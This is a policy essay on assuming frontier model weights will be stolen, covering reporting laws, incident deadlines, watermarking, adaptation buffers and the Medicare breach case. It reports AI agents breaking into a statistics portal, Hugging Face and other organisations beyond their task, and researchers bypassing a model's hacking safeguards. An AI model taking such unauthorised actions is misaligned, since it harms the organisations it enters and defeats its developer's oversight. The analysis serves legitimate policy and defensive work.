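Suppose ten developers each have five licensed models and renew every licence twice a year, for a total of 100 renewals. If each renewal takes 20 weeks of one person's work, the regulator needs about 44 reviewers working 45 weeks a year, nearly half the staff that the chairs of the EU code wanted for the AI Office's whole safety unit. Reviews after incidents or retraining would add to this.

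Hiring more staff would not keep reviewers from getting bored. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who have to approve a stream of requests from AI agents may tire and start rubber-stamping them. An official reading the fiftieth nearly identical renewal could do the same. Using AI reviewers instead carries a different risk. Models trained on similar data tend to share blind spots and be vulnerable to the same tricks, so two AI reviewers may be much less independent than two people.

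Regulators could save attention by having software continuously verify who can access the weights while officials concentrate on retrained models and new uses. Close human oversight has a precedent in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors full time at every operating reactor. Inspectors who know a site can notice a change without waiting for the next renewal. But they can also grow too close to the people they inspect, which is one reason to rotate them, as Gekker and colleagues recommend for AI security assessors.

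## Duties before, during and after a compromise

A thief may copy a model's weights between two checks, however often a regulator checks the developer. A law that assumes breach can therefore require the developer to prepare before any theft, warn others as soon as it suspects one, and help limit the damage afterwards. None of the AI laws described above divides its duties into these stages. The regime below is inferred from existing incident-reporting rules, an early study of AI emergencies, and several break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

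### The stolen-weights scenario of 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could handle three hypothetical emergencies. In one, an American developer has a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and plans to pause work on it until better safeguards are ready. US intelligence agencies have seen signs that foreign states know about the model. One of these states steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The state might lose control of these new models or use them against other countries.

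The study suggested that little could be done after the theft, because nobody can "unrelease" weights. It therefore recommended putting most of the effort into prevention, for instance by locking down the data centre or disrupting the attacker's operations beforehand. For AI emergencies in general, it recommended hotlines staffed by people trained to recognise such emergencies, regular drills, and written plans with contact details for AI companies and compute providers.

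This pessimism is more justified for the scenario than for theft in general. The thief in the scenario is a state that wants to do AI research and probably has its own chips, so rules on computing power help least. Defenders can do much more about a criminal group that has to rent its chips, or that attacks software somebody can still patch.

Some of the background has changed since 2024. The study relied on an executive order under which developers reported their security measures and safety tests to the federal government. President Trump later revoked that order, and California, New York and Illinois have since written reporting duties of their own. The study also raised the problem of employees who saw a danger and didn't know whom to tell. California must now run a channel through which developers and the public can report critical safety incidents. The study treated AI systems that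 hack without instructions as a future danger, but in 2026 such systems broke into several organisations, including a government agency.

### The Medicare breach and the cost of late notice

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

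The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post summarising the press coverage, the acting prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and Altman did not mention the breach.

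The news therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Fifty-four days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told the agency, and the last nine within the government.

The direct harm seems to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or anyone's credentials. But the agency's testers could still confirm the flaw on 15 September, so for 88 days anyone else who found it might have used it. The late notice also delayed defences elsewhere. At the end of September the government ordered departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). If it had been warned promptly in August, it could have given that order about four weeks sooner. The prime minister complained about the delay in disclosure, as Kobie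 reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

OpenAI said it had planned to give a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to get the facts right is reasonable, and a law can allow for this by requiring very little in the first report. California and New York both let a developer file a short report and amend it later.

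A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only part of the delay. With a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, OpenAI's warning would have arrived 26 days earlier than it did. With a 15-day deadline, it would have arrived 14 days earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

### Whether a theft of weights counts

A reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. California's law, in the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the exfiltration (unauthorised removal) of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Legislature used the same words in the RAISE Act. Under these provisions, a developer in either state does not have to report a theft that physically harms nobody, however capable the stolen model is.

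Both laws also require a warning within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this duty hardly helps when a model is stolen, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft counts as one only after it has injured somebody. A model that escaped by deceiving its developer might count under a separate heading, but an ordinary theft by a person would not.

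Earlier drafts covered more incidents. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows that the 2025 version covered theft or accidental release of weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An analysis for the California Legislature records that lawmakers narrowed certain categories to incidents that result in harm. The narrower wording spares companies from reporting every misused login, but it also removes the reports most useful to defenders, who need to hear about a theft before anyone uses the model.

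The Illinois General Assembly's act also names exfiltration, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes a similar condition on the result of the theft. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is broader, because the chapter that Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) drafted treats exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not it has injured anyone. According to the law firm BCLP, the code's deadline is five days for such a breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

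| Rule | Does theft of weights count? | Usual deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| **New York, from January 2027** | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| **Illinois, from January 2027** | Depends on the result | 72 hours | Having facts that support a reasonable belief |
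| **EU code (voluntary)** | Yes | 5 days | Becoming aware |

The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside California's law as well, since nobody was hurt. Even if the law had covered it, the report would have gone to an office in California, not to Australia. Australia had no such rule, and the government now plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would have to tell officials about incidents involving their systems. These are still plans. The official review asks the government to consider time limits for reports but sets none, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

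### Preparing before a theft

A developer's most useful preparation is a record of what each model could do in a thief's hands. A thief can train away the model's refusals and let it reason for as long as the available chips allow, so tests of the public service will understate the danger. For each kind of harm, the record would list the model's score under those conditions, the fewest chips that could produce it, and the people best able to defend against that harm. The developer should begin the record during training, because a thief may take an unfinished model. California and New York require summaries of a developer's own risk assessments, but neither state specifies tests of this kind.

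The developer also needs a response plan that names who may cut off a server's outgoing traffic at any hour without asking the chief executive. The plan should also settle some decisions in advance, such as when to stop an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A written rule that such movement always ends a run would have left them no decision to make, though it would also stop some harmless runs.

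Large developers in California and New York already have to explain how they respond to critical safety incidents. A theft of model weights that has hurt nobody does not count as such an incident, so a company could leave it out of its response plan and still comply.

Drills can expose simpler faults. A joint rehearsal would probably have shown OpenAI and Services Australia within a day that neither had a better channel than an inbox meant for the public. Wasil and colleagues propose that governments run such exercises regularly.

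Finally, a developer can mark its model so that the developer can recognise a copy elsewhere. The secret phrase that Banerjee suggests could serve as a mark, but a thief might erase it by retraining the model. Suppose the developer plants 20 phrases and retraining has an 80% chance of erasing each one. If the erasures are independent, the chance that at least one phrase survives is about 99% (1 − 0.8^20). The erasures may not be independent, though, since retraining that removes one phrase could well remove the rest.

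If each organisation that holds a copy received different phrases, a match would also show whose copy had leaked. A thief who learned the phrases could train the model to ignore them, so they should be kept secret and stored on a different system from the weights. By entering salted hashes of the phrases in a public log beforehand, the developer could later prove in court that it had not picked a phrase after seeing how somebody else's model answered. These checks work only if the developer can query the suspected copy.

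### Warning others on suspicion

The duty to warn should begin when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect a theft, because proof may take weeks. New York's "reasonable belief" standard is close to right, but it applies to too few events. The first notice needs to include only the model's name, the time of the suspicious transfer, the data's destination if known, and the developer's response so far.

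Cloud hosts need notice of a weight theft as quickly as the government does. If the thief copied the weights to a rented server, the company that owns the server may be able to suspend it before the thief moves the file again. Other developers that use the same contractor or software as the breached developer can also look for the intruder if they are notified.

Deciding when to warn likely targets is harder. If the record shows that the model is good at breaking into payment systems, banks should hear of the theft early. But if a developer sees 20 suspicious transfers a year and only one is a theft, the government can cope with 20 short notices, while banks would soon stop reading them. The law could require the developer to notify the government and the affected hosts at once, and likely targets when it confirms the theft or has failed to find an innocent explanation within three days.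 Warning many recipients may also alert the thief, so there is reason to suspend the servers first.

### Limiting the damage afterwards

A damage assessment establishes which version of the model the thief took, whether its safeguards were finished, and what else the thief's login could access. Companies do not always volunteer this information. After the 2026 break-ins, US congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had not explained what had happened to the credentials and data its models took. A law could require a preliminary assessment within two weeks and updates until the developer has closed every route the intruder used.

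After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the model. It can use that copy to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the people who maintain the software. The thief's copy would probably find many of the same flaws. The developer may find them sooner because it has more chips than most thieves, but a patch protects only those who install it. For biological threats, the equivalent is to give the record to the officials and companies that control dangerous materials.

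Somebody also has to keep watching for the model, by testing suspicious online services for its marks and searching cloud providers' customer records.

Compensation is the least developed of these duties. A fraud victim can rarely prove which model wrote the message, let alone that the model was stolen. New York's act creates no right for individuals to sue and preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, though ordinary liability law still applies. Making developers pay for all harm from stolen models, regardless of fault, would give them equally strong reasons to protect the weights and to hide a theft.

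A common fund would avoid the need to trace each harm to one model. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act, and a similar levy could finance payments to victims. If every developer paid the same rate, careful developers would subsidise careless ones, so the rate should depend on how well each protects its weights.

### One theft at an hour, three days and three months

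Suppose a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and the server can send at most one gigabit a second. A thief using a contractor's login starts to copy the file at 2 a.m. on a Monday. At that speed, the copy takes about 67 minutes.

| Time since the copying began | What defenders can still stop | What they can no longer stop |
|---|---|---|
| **One hour** | The last tenth of the transfer; use of the login elsewhere; perhaps the server receiving the file | Loss of the other 450 gigabytes |
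| **Three days** | Rented servers they can identify; the same attack on other developers; attacks through flaws that vendors can patch quickly | Private copies; a dangerous answer the thief has already obtained |
| **Three months** | Large deployments on rented chips; public services that sell the model; attacks on systems that owners have since repaired | Sales to other thieves; use on chips the thief owns; small numbers of questions anywhere |

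Cutting the connection after one hour would leave the thief with an incomplete file, which probably wouldn't run as it stood, though a skilled thief might repair some of the damage. Whether the connection can be cut in time depends on the limit on outgoing traffic. At ten gigabits a second, the thief would have finished in under seven minutes, while at a tenth of a gigabit the copying would have taken 11 hours. A quick response is therefore of little use unless someone has limited the transfer speed beforehand.

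By the third day, the thief has had time to get an answer from the stolen model that takes nine hours of reasoning, and notifying a cloud host is too late to prevent that. Patching and checks on customers can still prevent much of the harm that requires many copies of the model or many attempts. By the third month, defenders can do little except make the model harder to use at scale and its targets harder to attack. If the thief had injured nobody, neither California nor New York would require the developer to report the theft at any of these points. A developer that followed the EU code would have five days to report it after becoming aware of it.

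### Duties that begin on a fixed date

This timeline assumes that somebody noticed the theft, which is the regime's weakest assumption. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later (Fortune, 2026), and it took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. These agents were working on the company's own systems, and it had records to search. A state's intelligence service would try harder to leave no trace.

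Regulators could instead use a date-based trigger, treating a model's weights as leaked after a fixed period whether or not anyone had evidence of a theft. Suppose thieves steal 10 of 100 models at random times in the models' first year, and developers notice three of the thefts immediately and never notice the rest. Duties triggered by detection would apply to only three of the stolen models. A date 12 months after training would cover all ten, but on average six months after the theft, and it would also cover the 90 models that nobody had stolen. If duties began at detection or at 12 months, whichever came first, they would start immediately for three of the stolen models and after an average of six months for the other seven. Moving the date to six months would cut that average wait to about six weeks, but it would also impose the duties on the 90 unstolen models six months earlier.

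A fixed date suits only some duties. The date alone would not justify suspending servers or compensating victims, but it could oblige the developer to give defenders its record of what the model can do, search for the marks, and stop citing the secrecy of that model's weights as evidence that it is safe. These steps would be a fairly small burden if the date falls when open-weight models are likely to have caught up. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best of these models are less than a year behind, so defenders would soon need the same information anyway.

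The law should keep security duties in force after the date from which it treats a model as leaked, because the model may not have leaked. Otherwise, a developer might argue that there is no point in guarding it. For a model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon, even a six-month grace period may be too long, in which case preparation for a leak would have to begin on the day training ended.

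### The incentive not to look

Duties that apply only once a theft is detected give developers a financial reason not to detect it. Suppose a developer faces a 10% yearly chance of theft, and better monitoring would raise its chance of noticing one from 20% to 60%. If disclosing a theft costs $50 million in lost business and lawsuits, better monitoring adds an expected $2 million a year in disclosure costs (0.1 × 0.4 × $50 million), on top of its own price. New York's penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to report would not change this calculation, because a company that never learned of a theft would have no duty to report it.

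Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about what they do know. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters broke the story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The Medicare case could have a worse effect by discouraging companies from looking for breaches. OpenAI found that breach because it went looking, and it then faced public anger and a promise of new penalties. The anger was mostly about the delay, but a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to search old records.

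The usual response is a safe harbour. A developer that kept the required logs, searched them regularly and reported its suspicion within 72 hours would pay no fine for the theft itself, and nobody could use its report in court as proof of negligence. It would lose this protection if it lied, delayed its report or had ignored a known flaw. Victims could still claim from the fund. Without these limits, a careless company could escape liability by reporting promptly.

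Even a well-drafted safe harbour would remove only part of the cost, because much of the $50 million comes from customers leaving, which no statute can prevent. The law therefore also needs to require developers to look for compromises, even when they suspect nothing. Employees, cloud hosts and rivals can help, since California and New York accept reports from the public, and a company is less likely to stay silent if someone else may report the compromise first.

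Regulators could also measure how well a developer detects the theft of model weights. Outside testers would secretly copy a decoy file that resembled the weights and record whether anyone noticed. If staff caught four of ten attempts, their estimated detection rate would be 40%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A regulator would need to pool several years of tests before using the result to decide how early a model's fixed date should fall.

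## What delay is worth and how to divide effort between prevention and preparation

Even a secret that is bound to leak can be worth keeping for a while, because other people can use the time to prepare. The value of the delay depends on how they use it. If banks and hospitals fix none of their security flaws in the nine months before a hacking model leaks, the secrecy has only postponed the damage.

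### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer runs from a capability's first appearance in a frontier model until the capability is widely available, and it eventually ends even if nobody steals anything. The best models cost more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give the example of a program that recognises images with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021 because chips had become cheaper and algorithms needed fewer operations.

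Toner concludes that a government can monitor the most advanced AI models much more easily than it can keep a given capability from spreading. Only a few companies own the computing clusters that train the best models. But a government that wants to keep everyone from getting AI help making smallpox has to restrict every model above a certain level, and more people can build one each year. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, and inspectors eventually had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Indefinite nonproliferation, a lasting effort to stop dangerous AI from spreading, would similarly become more invasive and less effective over time.

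Many opponents of nonproliferation stop at this point, which Toner considers a mistake because the danger remains. She proposes working hard during the buffer instead. Governments could teach power grid operators what AI-driven attacks will look like, pay for defensive software built on the best models, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert on cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also supports lengthening the buffer, either by modestly delaying a capability's spread or by forecasting the capability earlier so that work can start sooner.

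### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of five events: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Guarding model weights acts on the second event, the capability's spread. Adaptation means reducing the damage while taking the capability's development and spread as given, which assume breach also requires. The table shows the three forms of adaptation with some of the paper's examples.

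| Form of adaptation | A criminal uses AI-written emails to steal an arms maker's documents | Terrorists use AI to attack critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoidance:** make the harmful use harder or costlier | Make staff contact details hard to find | Cooperate across borders to track and prosecute attackers |
| **Defence:** stop the use from causing the first harm | Train staff to spot false emails; let very few people open sensitive files | Use AI to find and patch flaws; share warnings |
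| **Remedy:** limit the damage that follows | Keep some misleading documents on the same servers | Give hospitals backup power; rehearse restarting the grid |

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. They do not rank these responses or estimate what any of them would achieve, and they acknowledge that adaptation can be slow. For example, people understood the dangers of smoking for decades before governments acted.

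Climate policy involves a similar choice between cutting emissions and adapting to warming. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. This figure describes how governments and investors have split the money, so it doesn't show how money should be split for AI.

### The nonproliferation debate

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of dangerous models and building safeguards into AI systems. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan attack a broader target, which they call extraordinary government intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

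1. It restricts people because of harms that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated them.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can provide a delay of a few months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and its powers would grow with every new technology. They point to the US government's attempt to control encryption software. The government eventually gave up, but the controls would have kept a basic security tool from the public. They would rather spend on resilience, for instance by testing the defences of schools and hospitals. They admit that the US government is bad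 at this kind of work, which needs legislation, funding and many cooperating agencies. Restrictions are tempting partly because the executive branch can impose them alone.

The US export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, is a useful test of their criteria. The order was precautionary and affected every customer. Officials used existing export law, but the order took effect at once through a letter to one company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The order therefore probably did little to delay attackers, but it took Mythos 5 away from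 the people using it to defend software. The government did not approve its return to a set of US organisations until two weeks later.

This was one badly aimed order, and a better one might have gained time with fewer drawbacks. A reader of the Knight essay replied on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that some interim nonproliferation might be needed very soon, or already, and cited Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, supports open release. His company used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and he argues that the same systems could fend off millions of other attacks.

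The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks, while governments invest in preparedness. Most of these writers want some delay and a lot of preparation, but they disagree about how much freedom to give up for each month of delay.

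### How long the buffer lasts now

The best available measure of the buffer is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

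Other measurements are broadly similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions and four to six months on public tests, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the public questions. CAISI, in a US government evaluation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

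A working estimate is therefore that open-weight models match the hacking ability of frontier models four to seven months later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November. AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. But a government that assumes breach shouldn't wait for a test to confirm that an equivalent exists, and by December 2026 it would be planning as though criminals had one.

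The estimate does not carry over to biology, because AISI tested only hacking. It also measures the buffer from a model's release. The company knows what the model can do some time before then, so an early warning to the government would make the buffer longer.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use a buffer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to a group of large companies and foundations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

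The model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a hash of the details until a fix was ready.

Repairs were much slower than discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Some of the others were still within the customary 90 days before disclosure, and some maintainers had probably issued patches that Anthropic didn't count. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down. Kapoor and Narayanan call the project important but insufficient, since many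 schools, hospitals and small government offices have nobody to do this work.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Anthropic added separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model. When they detect one, a weaker model answers instead. Vetted defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

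The buffer for hacking remained after this general release because an ordinary customer who asked Fable 5 for an attack would get the weaker model. That protection depended on the safeguards holding and the weights staying secret. A thief who took the weights on 9 June could have used the model without those safeguards while many of the reported flaws were probably still unpatched.

The buffer depended on restricting access to Mythos Preview, but that restriction had already failed once, when an unauthorised group reached the model on its launch day. Fortune reports that the group guessed where to find the model partly from details of Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

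Z.ai's buffer for GLM-5.3 was much shorter. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

### A model of exposure

A simple model shows what delay and preparation each contribute. Exposure is the time during which attackers have a capability and defenders are not ready for it:

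months of exposure = month when defences are ready − month when attackers get the capability

Exposure is zero if the defences are ready before attackers get the capability. Suppose a new model can break into hospital networks, its weights leak in month 6, and the hospitals will be ready in month 18. The third column below gives the exposure if theft is the only way for attackers to get the capability. The last column assumes an open-weight model matches the new model in month 7 regardless of any theft, which is the long end of the four-to-seven-month estimate.

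| Leak | Defences ready | Exposure from theft alone | Exposure with an open-weight match in month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Month 9 | Month 18 | 9 months | 11 months |
| Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Month 9 | Month 12 | 3 months | 5 months |
| Month 6 | Never | No end | No end |

In the third column, a month of delay is worth the same as a month of faster preparation, so the better investment is whichever costs less per month. If $30 million spent on security delays the leak by three months and the same amount spent on repairs makes hospitals ready six months sooner, the repairs gain twice as much time.

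The case for preparation is even stronger when an equivalent open-weight model is close to release. If attackers can download one in month 7, delaying the leak from month 6 to month 9 saves only one month, and so does preventing the theft altogether. Defences that are ready six months sooner still save the full six months. Weight security is therefore worth most for capabilities that open-weight developers are unlikely to match soon.

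In practice, defences become ready in stages. If half the hospitals are ready by month 9 and the rest by month 18, a leak in month 6 leaves all of them exposed for three months and half of them for another nine. The average exposure is 7.5 months per hospital, compared with 12 if none were ready until month 18. It makes sense to start with the hospitals whose failure would do the most harm, even if this means finishing the last one later.

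A defence against a software flaw is ready only when users install the patch, and a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox patches into working attacks before users had received the update, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them. The blogger jyn argues that installation is now the hardest part, because critical systems may need a technician on site or a carefully staged update, and a Linux patch does not protect a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012.

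### Whether planning for a breach weakens prevention

People tend to take more risks when somebody else will bear the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. A developer that sees the government preparing for stolen weights might spend less on guarding them. Prevention and preparation also compete for the same security engineers.

In the exposure model, preparation backfires only if it brings the leak forward by more months than it brings the defences forward. Suppose preparation makes hospitals ready in month 12 instead of month 18, but the developer relaxes its security and the leak comes in month 4 instead of month 6. Exposure then lasts eight months, which is longer than the six the government hoped for but shorter than the original 12. Backfiring seems unlikely when the company has commercial reasons to protect its weights, though nobody has measured the effect. A levy that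 charges careless developers more would make it even less likely.

Preparation may also discourage theft. Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterring attackers by threatening punishment and deterring them by making success less likely. A criminal group has less reason to steal a hacking model if its targets have already fixed the flaws the model would find. Those fixes would not discourage a state that wants the model for AI research.

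### Harm that nobody can repair

The remedy stage offers little for harms such as deaths in a pandemic, which cannot be reversed the way a bank can refund a stolen deposit. The important quantity for these harms is the chance that a catastrophe happens at all. If that chance is 1% for each month of exposure, it is 11.4% over 12 months (1 − 0.99^12), 8.6% over nine months and 5.9% over six months. Delay and preparation both still help, but any exposure leaves some risk of harm that money cannot undo.

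If no defence exists, only delay helps, and a short delay helps very little. At the same 1% monthly risk, a leak in month 6 gives a 42% chance of catastrophe by the end of the fifth year, compared with 40% for a leak in month 9. The three extra months matter far more if researchers use them to find a defence. Heim and Pilz advise governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers, and to develop ways of substantially delaying their spread, including tighter control of access to computing power.

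People can be too quick to conclude that no defence exists. Kapoor and Narayanan point out, for example, that better screening of synthetic DNA orders would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI. The case for delay is stronger when the danger comes from the AI itself. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, because societies have long experience of adapting to new weapons but none of controlling machines more capable than humans.

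### When the buffer is too short

A buffer of four to seven months is short for a government. US agencies, for example, have been slow to plan for zero trust. jyn expects an open-weight model to match the much stronger GPT-6 Astra by about September 2027 and urges the whole industry to finish its repairs before then. Toner herself is pessimistic about how the world would fare if several new threats arrived together within a few years.

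This is a serious objection to relying on the buffer alone, but it doesn't favour secrecy over preparation. If defences take 18 months and attackers get the capability in month 5, the exposure lasts 13 months. Finishing the defences in month 15 would shorten it by three months, though most of it would remain. Stronger weight security would not shorten it at all if the attackers had used an open-weight model.

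The more promising response is to start preparing earlier. If a developer warned the government three months before release, a buffer of four to seven months would become seven to ten. Some defences need no warning, since hospitals benefit from backup power and tested recovery plans whatever the next model can do. A warning is one more sensitive document that could leak, so it should describe the kind of danger without including results that would help an attacker.

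### Secure weights and the race to build AI

Weight security also affects how hard companies and states compete. If a rival can steal the leader's model within two months, winning the race brings only a brief advantage and losing it does little harm. Secure weights make the advantage last longer. If a state values a lead at $1 billion a month, a two-month lead is worth $2 billion and a 12-month lead $12 billion, so the state might spend more and test less to win the longer lead.

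But theft can also force a careful leading developer to hurry. In the stolen-weights scenario that Wasil and colleagues studied, secure weights would have let the developer pause without its work going to someone who would keep going. A rival that can no longer steal might become more willing to negotiate, though it might also spend more on its own research.

Nobody has shown which effect is larger, and both are smaller if rivals can catch up within months without stealing anything. The risk of racing is a poor reason to leave weights exposed, because criminals could take them as well as states. A better response is to combine stronger security with agreements on testing, so that developers with a longer lead can use it to be cautious. Preparation, such as patching a hospital's computers, largely avoids the problem because it does not change who is ahead in AI.

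### How to divide the effort

Governments can protect model weights while also fixing the weaknesses a thief would exploit, much as NIST expects most organisations to mix perimeter and zero-trust methods. The right mix depends on the type of harm. The entries below are inferences from the arguments and estimates above.

| Harm | What delay buys | What preparation can do | Where extra effort should go |
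|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks on flawed software** | A few months to patch | A great deal, if users install the patches | Preparation, especially installation |
| **Fraud and propaganda** | Almost nothing, because small open-weight models are enough | Better checks by banks and online platforms | Preparation |
| **Engineered pathogens** | Time to build screening and medical defences | A fair amount, but it can't undo deaths | Both, starting before the model is finished |
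| **AI research by a rival state** | A longer lead for the developer | Little | Weight security |
| **AI that escapes human control** | Time for research on how to control it | Unknown | Prevention |

For software attacks, the next dollar should probably go to a hospital's technicians rather than another layer of security around a model's weights. For pathogens, a government should be reluctant to sacrifice either prevention or preparation for the other. A lab that trains a model with dangerous biological abilities needs strong security from the first day, because screening and vaccines may take longer to build than any likely buffer before those abilities spread.

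The division of effort also has to change as the gap between open-weight and closed models shrinks. A government that planned in 2025 around the middle of AISI's range would have expected eight months of warning. The middle of the 2026 range is five and a half months, so it would now have to finish its repairs ten or eleven weeks sooner.
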